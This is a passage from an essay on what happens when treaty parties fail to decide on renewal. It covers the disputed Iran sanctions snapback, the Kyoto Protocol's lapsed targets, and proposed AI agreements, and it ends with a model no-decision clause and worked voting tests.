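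France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the JCPOA, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the resolution was due to end. On 19 September, a draft to keep the sanctions lifted needed nine votes and received four, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* (2025). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the resolution's ten-year term by six months, to 18 April 2026, and lost by the same margin. The three European governments and the United States treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

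### Whether the European complaint was valid

The British representative told the Council that the resolution required only that a participant give notice of an issue it believed to be significant non-performance. France's representative said that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019, exceeded every limit in the agreement and restricted the IAEA's inspectors.

Russia had already made the fullest case against the procedure, raising three main objections in an explanatory note attached to Polyanskiy's *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025).

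The first objection was that the Europeans had skipped the JCPOA's own dispute procedure. Under paragraph 36, a complaint goes first to a Joint Commission of all the participants, then to their foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board, and only then to the Council. The Europeans relied on a January 2020 letter invoking this procedure, but Russia answered that the Joint Commission had never decided to activate it. The note treats the JCPOA, which the Council annexed to its resolution, as an inseparable part of that resolution. On that reading, a notification sent before the earlier steps were complete would have no effect.

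Russia's second objection was that a state cannot claim rights under an agreement while breaking its own obligations. The note cites the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia for this principle. The European governments had kept sanctions that the JCPOA required them to lift on 18 October 2023.

The third was that Iran had not failed to perform in the relevant sense. Iran reduced its compliance a year after the United States left the agreement and reimposed its own sanctions, and paragraph 36 allows a participant with an unresolved complaint to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

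The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans. Paragraph 11 makes the procedure depend on what a participant believes, and paragraph 10 only encourages participants to use the JCPOA's procedures. Russia's best support is paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, which requires a notification to describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure. That gives the Council a reason to expect such efforts, but it does not require the state to obtain the Joint Commission's permission.

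The Russian note weakens its own argument on this point. It says that the dispute procedure has serious gaps, such as when the countdown begins and which days count, and that the participants had to fix these by consensus before anyone could use it. Iran was a participant, so if the note is right, Iran could have prevented the return of sanctions by refusing to agree on how the procedure worked. It is hard to believe that governments that had designed snapback to avoid a Russian or Chinese veto meant to give one to Iran.

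The objection about European non-performance is harder to dismiss, because the Europeans admitted that they had kept some sanctions. They could reply that Iran had broken its commitments first, and Iran could reply that the United States had broken its own before that. The resolution does not provide a judge to decide who was first in breach. Each participant can act on its own belief about non-performance, which makes the procedure quick but allows anyone who thinks that belief insincere to challenge the procedure's legitimacy.

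### Whether the resolution expired in October 2025

Whether Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October 2025 also depended on the dispute about the complaint, because under paragraph 9 the resolution does not expire after ten years if the old sanctions have returned. Each side could therefore say that the resolution had worked automatically and that no further vote was needed.

| Question | European governments and the United States | Iran and Russia |
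|---|---|---|
| Was the notification of 28 August valid? | Yes | No |
| What followed from the failed vote of 19 September? | The old sanctions returned on 27 September | Nothing |
| What happened on 18 October? | The expiry did not take place | Resolution 2231 ended, and the old sanctions ended with it |
| What must UN members do now? | Enforce the sanctions | Nothing under these resolutions |

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council there "has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" and that the resolution would cease to have effect on 18 October, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The British representative said all UN members were obliged to comply with the sanctions.

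In a letter dated 18 October, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that paragraph 8 had ended the resolution on schedule because the Council had never voted to change the timetable (Iranian Foreign Ministry, 2025). He added that the Secretary-General and UN staff had no power to revive sanctions or to declare that they had returned. He also cited a statement by the 121-member Non-Aligned Movement that the resolution should terminate in accordance with paragraph 8.

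These arguments mostly depend on the earlier one. If the notification was valid, the sanctions returned because the Council failed to stop them, and UN staff did not need any power to revive them. The passage Araghchi quoted from the Non-Aligned Movement does not address the notification either. His claim that the two votes in September had shown an "absence of consensus" about the notification's validity is weaker. The purpose of snapback was to let sanctions return when the Council could not agree, so it did not require consensus, or even a majority, in favour of them.

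The Council's handling of the notification gives the Europeans some further support. South Korea, as president, put the first draft to a vote under Resolution 2231. The draft's preamble, in the text reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, took note of "notifications made pursuant to paragraph 11". Russia voted for the draft but said it supported only the operative paragraph, which would have kept the sanctions lifted. The preamble cannot settle the matter, though, because the Council rejected the draft.

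### A default that still needed votes

More than a year later, the two groups of governments still act on opposite views of the law. A deadlock over the NPT in 1995 might have had a similar result. In June 2026, eight Western and Arab states called on all UN members to carry out the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Russia and China have used their Council seats to obstruct the sanctions.

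They could do so because snapback restored the sanctions automatically but could not administer them. It also restored a panel of experts to monitor compliance, but the Council never approved the members the Secretary-General proposed. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate for a year, but Russia and China vetoed it (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The Russian ambassador said the proposal had no legal basis because the snapback had been illegal. By October, the United States was promoting a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

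The default still helped the governments that wanted it, because they can claim a basis in UN law for freezing Iranian assets and stopping arms shipments. Otherwise they would have had to ask the Council for new sanctions, which Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed. But the default only moved the likely point of dispute. Nobody doubts what the text prescribes after a valid notification, so governments that dislike the result have argued that the notification was invalid.

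### The Kyoto Protocol after 2012

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997 under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, set emission targets for industrialised countries. Article 3.1 limited these targets to a first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012. The protocol itself has no end date. Article 3.9 allows later targets to be set by amendment, and Article 27 lets a party withdraw on a year's notice.

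If the parties did nothing, the Kyoto Protocol would continue, but the industrialised countries would have no emissions targets after 31 December 2012. The drafters had tried to prevent this by requiring the parties to start considering new targets at least seven years before the first period ended. The parties began on time, in 2005, but did not agree to a second period until their Durban conference at the end of 2011, according to the *Summary of the Doha Climate Change Conference*. They adopted the amendment setting the new targets in Doha on 8 December 2012, about three weeks before the old ones expired.

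An amendment could enter into force only after three-quarters of the parties, or 144 of 192, had accepted it, which could not happen in three weeks. The conference tried to cover the interim with provisional application, which lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the negotiating states agree. A state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, so provisional application is easier to leave than a treaty in force.

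Negotiators in Doha had to decide whether the amendment would apply provisionally to a party that took no action. One option in a draft published by the UNFCCC referred to parties that notified the Depositary that they were "not able to provisionally apply" the amendment, which suggests that the others would have been expected to apply it. Under the other option, a party would apply the amendment provisionally only if it chose to. The final decision, in the UNFCCC's record of the conference, follows the second option. It recognises that parties "may provisionally apply the amendment" and asks those that do to notify the Depositary.

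The remaining parties were to carry out their commitments for the second period from 1 January 2013 in line with their national laws. This requirement came from a conference decision, which lacks the legal force of an amendment, so for these parties it was closer to a political undertaking. The European Union, for example, relied mainly on climate laws it had already passed for the years to 2020.

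Japan and Russia remained parties to the Kyoto Protocol but let their targets end without taking on new ones for the second period, and Canada withdrew in December 2012. None of the three had to argue that the protocol had lapsed, because being a party no longer committed them to further cuts.

The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the protocol's second commitment period. For eight years, governments that had agreed on targets planned, reported and traded emission credits around them, although the targets were not yet binding under a treaty in force. The parties have not adopted a third period. The protocol is still in force but has no current targets, and most climate diplomacy now takes place under the Paris Agreement of 2015.

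Kyoto's default thus prevented a dispute about whether the treaty existed, but did little to protect the obligations governments had negotiated it to create. Provisional application helped only governments that were already willing to continue. The NPT did not have this weakness in 1995, because its main obligations have no expiry dates of their own and would all have continued if the treaty had continued after a deadlock.

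## How to write a no-decision clause for an AI agreement

Governments have begun to make treaties about AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up an AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Researchers have also drafted much stricter agreements, which would limit the most advanced AI or have several governments build it together. No government has adopted these drafts, but they show how researchers have handled duration. Some would continue indefinitely, while others set a deadline with no provision for what happens if the parties miss it.

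### Existing treaties and drafts

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It commits governments to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention has no end date, so it continues unchanged if the parties decide nothing. Under Article 35, a party may withdraw at any time without giving reasons, and its withdrawal takes effect a little over three months after it gives notice.

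Under Article 28, an amendment to the convention takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so one government could keep an outdated rule in place. This matters less than it would in a treaty with technical limits, since the convention mostly sets out broad principles and does not cover national defence. The convention has one small gap like the NPT's. The parties must adopt rules of procedure for their conference by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force, but Article 23 has no fallback if they cannot agree.

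Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, propose much tighter rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. Their draft prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual computer calculations) and puts large clusters of AI chips under inspection.

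The draft has unlimited duration. A party may withdraw on the same grounds as under the NPT, but it must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Amendments need the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block changes to the main rules. Scher and colleagues intended this to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

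*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also has unlimited duration but adds defaults for smaller decisions. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical secretariat could change the training limits at once, but the change would end after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. If the Council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, it would vote, and the change would fail without a majority of the members present and voting. An amendment recommended by the Council would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days.

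These rules are clear about the result of inaction, but that result is not always the safer one. The Council would have fifteen members and need ten for a quorum, so six members could end an emergency limit on dangerous training by staying away from the meeting.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses on how an agreement should end, a question earlier proposals mostly neglected. Finke imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to cap the computing power used to train a model. The agreement "should end after 5 years", and during that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it".

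Finke does not cover the case in which the parties agree on neither. The words "should end after 5 years" suggest that the agreement would then lapse. But the parties would not need to agree to terminate an agreement that lapsed anyway, which suggests that it would continue. Article X.2 of the NPT has much the same ambiguity. Finke's survey of earlier treaties includes the NPT but describes it as having a "25-year initial duration", which is the main premise of the argument that the treaty would have lapsed, and does not mention that the NPT lacks a default for when the parties fail to decide. Finke was making a recommendation in a short workshop paper, so the gap is understandable, though a government that copied the recommendation into a treaty would have less excuse for it.

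Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a treaty for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The United States and eight other countries would found the project under an "interim arrangement". They would replace this arrangement with definitive ones within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

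That clause has a deadline but no consequence for missing it. If the interim arrangement continued, the United States would keep 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, and would have little reason to hurry. If it lapsed, the members could be left with an extremely powerful AI system and no agreed rules for controlling it. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation of the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how governments reached interim agreements quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973, four years after those talks began, and the members of an AGI project might not have that much time.

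| Text | Duration | If the parties decide nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | No end date | The convention continues unchanged |
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | The agreement continues unchanged |
| If Anyone Builds It | Unlimited | The treaty continues, but emergency changes end after 30 days |
| Finke | Five years, perhaps two more | Not stated |
| Forethought | Interim, until 2045 at the latest | Not stated in the clause that sets the deadline |

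Diplomats may soon have to write such a clause for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to open a path towards an international agreement. Most wanted it to be legally binding, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations, so the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028 without a mandate to conclude a treaty (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). If the talks produce a treaty, its drafters will have to choose between an unlimited term and a fixed one. If they choose a fixed term, they will also have to specify what happens if the treaty is not renewed. The talks are part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has no end date, so a protocol to that convention would probably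 default to an unlimited term.

### What a clause has to settle

Article X.2 left most of the following questions to argument. A drafter can answer each of them in a sentence or two.

1. On what date does the agreement end, if it ends at all? A calendar date is safest, because a date that depends on an event needs someone to certify the event. Forethought would, if necessary, have an expert committee decide when AGI had arrived, and any member that wanted to delay the definitive arrangements would have a reason to contest the finding.
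2. When must the parties meet? They should meet early enough to fail once and try again before the end date. The clause also needs to name who convenes the meeting, and who may do so if that person or government does not.
3. Who may vote? States can join, give notice of withdrawal or change governments in the months around a conference, so the clause should fix the day that determines the list of voters.
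4. How does the conference count a majority? If an agreement has 60 parties and the rule counts only states present and voting, 16 can decide for everyone when 31 attend. Requiring a majority of all the parties protects states that stay away, but makes a failure to decide more likely.
5. How do the parties vote on rival options? Separate votes on each option avoid the split that the single ballot of 1995 could have caused, but the clause then needs a rule for choosing between two options that both pass.
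6. What follows a boycott or a deadlock? The result should be the same for both, and for a conference that never meets. Otherwise governments will choose the kind of failure that suits them.
7. May the conference attach conditions? Some states might renew a cap on training only if others shared their technology or published safety tests. If the drafters allow this, they must also name someone to judge whether those states have done so.
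8. Can the parties use the renewal clause again? Venezuela and South Africa's lawyers disagreed about this for Article X.2.
9. Who rules on disputes, and which rules apply in the meantime? The European convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means. Scher and colleagues send them to the Executive Council, where the United States and China could be judging their own conduct. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, the article on disputes is only a heading.

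The last question needs a faster answer than it did in 1995, because a developer could finish a training run that the agreement was meant to prevent while governments waited a year or more for a court's opinion.

The answer to the sixth question should also depend only on the date. A default that takes effect without a complaint or certificate gives governments less to dispute than the snapback procedure in Resolution 2231 did.

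### Four possible defaults

#### Continuation

Under continuation, the whole agreement stays in force until the parties decide otherwise. Developers have no end date to prepare for, and a minority cannot end the agreement by blocking a vote. A mistaken continuation is also easier to correct than a mistaken lapse. Governments can relax a limit a year late, but they may be unable to recall a dangerous model once someone has trained and copied it. People who expect very large benefits from faster AI will find this last argument less persuasive, because they count every unnecessary year of limits as a serious loss.

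The drawback is that outdated rules can become permanent. Italy and Switzerland feared this in 1967 because nuclear technology was changing, and AI changes much faster. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data make models trained with the same amount of computing more capable over time. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would therefore restrain developers less each year unless someone lowered it. The cap could instead become too strict if researchers found reliable ways to make advanced AI safe, but a government whose companies were behind could still refuse to lift it.

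Part of the solution is to let a technical body update the numbers without reopening the treaty, as both superintelligence drafts do. That body can also deadlock, so its decisions need a default too. A treaty that continues by default may also discourage governments from joining. Finke rates an agreement with no condition for relaxing it as poor at preserving national sovereignty, and one with a fixed time limit as somewhat better.

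#### Lapse

A lapse at a fixed date makes it easier for cautious governments to join, and the result if the parties fail to decide is as clear as it was for New START. It also stops a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent through neglect. This matters most for a joint development project. Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and should therefore have "explicitly interim governance arrangements".

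Lapse has a serious weakness for an agreement that limits AI, however, because developers can prepare for it. Finke warns that developers who are confident the agreement will not be renewed could spend its last months getting ready to increase their efforts. The parties might then have to extend the limits to cover these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

Suppose an agreement caps training runs but lets companies build data centres to run existing models. A year before the end date, one company starts building far more capacity than it needs to run those models. Its rival cannot tell whether the parties will renew the agreement, so it builds too. By the time the conference meets, both companies have spent heavily on equipment that will pay off only if the cap ends, and both are lobbying their governments to let it end. Finke expects the end date to give companies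 an occasion to coordinate this kind of pressure. They would not need much warning, since the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, according to figures Finke cites.

Letting the agreement lapse when the parties fail to decide also allows anyone who can prevent a majority to end it. With 60 parties and a rule that requires 31 votes, 30 states could do so by not attending.

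#### A short automatic bridge

A bridge keeps the whole agreement in force for one short period after a failed conference, after which the outcome stated in the agreement takes effect. This gives delegates a second chance to decide and allows for ordinary delays. The bridge has to begin automatically, because one that needs a vote can fail for the same reasons as the main decision.

A bridge only postpones the default. If the agreement lapses when the bridge ends, developers have the same reason to prepare as before, but a later date to prepare for. Delegates who know they have more time may also save their concessions for the second deadline. The drafters can limit this by keeping the bridge short, but a company has built a data centre in four months, so even with a six-month bridge, a developer that started building only after the conference failed could be ready when the bridge ended.

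#### Core limits only

The parties could also let most of the agreement end while a few core limits continue with no end date. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, which does not include this division, the core might be the ban on the largest training runs and the chip inspections needed to verify it. The rules on smaller training runs could then end without a vote, but no party could free itself to race by blocking a decision.

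The hard part is deciding years in advance which provisions belong in the core. Inspections have to be included, since nobody could check the ban without them, but many reluctant states most want to escape them. Some provisions that look like details may also turn out to be essential. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms because it would weaken the cap on computing power, so dropping those restrictions would gradually undermine the core.

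This default can also undo the bargain behind an agreement. States without advanced AI might accept a cap in return for access to technology or a share of the profits. If only the cap survived a deadlock, they would still be bound by it but would lose what they had been promised. Many non-nuclear states feared much the same in 1995. To be fair, the surviving core would have to include some of each side's commitments.

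| Default | Who gains by blocking a decision | Main danger when AI changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | States that like the present rules | Nobody can correct limits that have become too weak or too strict |
| Lapse | States and companies that want no limits | Developers prepare to race before the end date |
| Bridge, then a stated result | Whoever prefers the stated result | Negotiators wait for the second deadline |
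| Core limits only | States that want to drop the other rules | The remaining limits are outdated, or fail without the rules that have ended |

For an agreement meant to prevent irreversible harm, the best choice is probably a bridge followed by core limits. It sets no date when all restrictions end, and it does not preserve every detail of the original text. A joint project needs a different default, because the danger there is that the strongest member will keep its temporary advantage. The founders could agree that the strongest member will lose some of its votes if they miss the deadline for definitive arrangements, which would give that member a reason to negotiate.

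### A model clause

The following clause is a proposal for an invented agreement that entered into force on 1 January 2030. Articles 1 to 6 contain the core limits, the inspections that check them, a procedure for updating the numbers and a right to withdraw.

1. This agreement applies in full until the end of 31 December 2034, Coordinated Universal Time (the end date).
2. The depositary shall open a conference of the parties at least nine months before the end date. If it does not, any ten parties may convene the conference. A conference that opens late has the same powers, and the delay changes no date in this article.
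3. The conference may renew the full agreement for five years, renew it for two years, or end it. It may not attach conditions. A renewal runs from the end date, or from the day of the vote if the full agreement has already stopped applying. A decision to end the agreement takes effect on the end date or 90 days after the vote, whichever is later.
4. Each state that is a party on the day the conference opens has one vote on each option, and the conference votes on all three at the same time. An option passes if more than half of all those states vote for it. If more than one passes, the option with the most votes prevails or, in a tie, the one that comes first in paragraph 3. The conference may repeat the vote until an option passes.
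5. If no option has passed by the end date, for whatever reason, the full agreement continues for six months. If none has passed by then, only Articles 1 to 6 and this article continue, with no end date. Any ten parties may then convene a conference with the powers in paragraph 3.
6. This article applies again to each renewed period, and the last day of that period becomes the new end date.
7. A party may challenge a result within 30 days. A tribunal of three members, whom the parties appoint when the agreement enters into force, shall rule within a further 30 days, and its ruling binds all parties. The depositary's published result applies until the tribunal rules, and becomes final if the tribunal does not rule in time.

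The words "for whatever reason" in paragraph 5 mean that a boycott, a deadlock and a missed meeting all have the same result. A vote to end the agreement takes effect after at least 90 days. A challenge and a ruling can take 60 days, so the delay prevents the agreement from ending while the tribunal is still considering whether the vote was valid.

The right to withdraw has to stay in force along with the core limits. Otherwise a state could be bound by a treaty with no end date and no way to leave, since Article 56 of the Vienna Convention generally does not allow withdrawal from a treaty that has no provision for it.

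The depositary also has real power under this clause, because its count stands unless the tribunal overturns it. Opponents of indefinite extension would not have trusted the NPT's three Depositaries to do the counting. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* names the UN Secretary-General as depositary, which would suit the clause better.

### Four tests

The agreement has 60 parties, so an option needs 31 votes. All the figures are invented.

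| Test | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott | 28 for five years, none against, 32 absent | No decision: full agreement until 30 June 2035, then core limits |
| Three-way split, each state supports one option | 25 for five years, 20 for two years, 15 for ending | No decision: same result as the boycott |
| Three-way split, some states support two options | 30 for five years, 34 for two years, 15 for ending | Renewal until 31 December 2036 |
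| Late meeting, February 2035 | 40 for five years, 12 against, 8 absent | Renewal until 31 December 2039 |
| Contested count | 31 for five years, 24 against, 5 absent, with one of the 31 in dispute | Renewal stands unless the tribunal rejects the disputed vote |

In the boycott, 32 states stay away, hoping to bring the agreement down. They prevent a renewal and escape the other rules, but the core limits still bind them from July 2035. A rule that counted only the states present would have stopped them, but it would also have let 28 states renew the agreement for all 60.

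The outcome of the three-way split depends on whether states will accept a second choice. Suppose 14 of the 25 states that prefer five years also vote for two, and 5 of the 20 that prefer two years also vote for five. The two-year renewal then passes with 34 votes, while the five-year renewal falls one vote short with 30. If each group votes only for its favourite, perhaps hoping that the others will give way, nothing passes. The clause therefore also needs a default, because a voting rule can reveal a possible compromise but cannot force states to support it.

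A pandemic delays the third conference until 20 February 2035, seven weeks after the end date. The bridge keeps the agreement in force until the end of June, so there is clearly still an agreement to renew. If the conference had opened in September instead, only the core limits would have been in force. It could still have restored the full agreement, but for more than two months developers could lawfully have done anything the core limits allowed.

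The count is contested because one state has two rival governments. Each has sent a delegation, and the depositary accepts the one that votes for renewal. The vote takes place on 10 October 2034, so the tribunal must rule by 9 December. If it rejects the disputed vote, renewal fails with 30 votes, exactly half of the parties. The conference then has three weeks to vote again before the bridge begins. The full agreement applies throughout, whichever side is right.

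These tests treat the 60 parties as equals, but only a few states can build the most advanced AI. If the United States and China both voted against renewal, 31 other states could still pass it, and the renewed agreement might be worth very little. The drafters could require the majority to include both countries, or weight the votes as Forethought does. Either change would make decisions better reflect which states can build advanced AI, but it would let one or two governments block them, so the default would apply more often.

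A default also cannot keep a state in the agreement if it is free to withdraw. With the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, a dissatisfied government could give notice on the day the conference failed and leave before the six-month bridge ended. The twelve-month period in the draft by Scher and colleagues would keep it in the agreement for the whole bridge and some time afterwards. By then, the other parties would know whether they had to manage without it.

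### When vagueness is the price of agreement

A diplomat might object that a clause this explicit would never survive a negotiation. Some governments will join only if the agreement ends unless they renew it, and others only if it continues unless they end it. A vague clause lets both groups sign and give their parliaments the interpretation those parliaments prefer. This worked well for the NPT, which most states joined without ever having to settle the dispute about its 25-year clause. Vagueness can also leave a decision to people who will know more, which is attractive because AI is so unpredictable.

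The NPT's history supports this objection less than it seems to. Soviet and American negotiators discussed a deadlock in 1967, but the record does not show that anyone proposed a default and was refused. The negotiators may have needed a vague clause to reach agreement, or they may have run out of time. The vague clause also had a drawback, as it left governments uncertain for years about whether the treaty would survive 1995, although that uncertainty may have helped persuade reluctant states to accept the extension.

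It is reasonable to leave decisions to better-informed people, but the default need not be vague. Finke would let a later organisation work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, because nobody can specify them well today. The parties could accept that and still state which limits apply until they agree on the conditions.

Vagueness is also riskier in an AI agreement than in the NPT. The NPT's negotiators put the problem off for 25 years, but an AI agreement with a five-year term might reach its first deadline while many of the officials who negotiated it were still in office. Compliance may also depend more on clear rules. Finke assumes that governments will be unable to shut down each other's AI development and so will comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that broke the rules would damage its reputation much less if it could plausibly argue that the agreement had lapsed.

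In some negotiations, the only choice will be between an agreement with a vague no-decision clause and no agreement. If the limits are worth having, a few years under the vague agreement may be better than nothing, and governments can try to fix the clause before the deadline. But they should first offer compromises between permanence and lapse. One is a bridge period after which only the core limits continue. This gives something to both sides, because part of the agreement ends without a vote and part survives.

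If even that fails, the parties could leave the default open but agree on a tribunal to decide it and on which rules apply in the meantime. That would be easier to negotiate because neither side would have to concede the point in advance. The tribunal would need to hear the question soon after the agreement entered into force, while governments did not yet know which answer would favour them.
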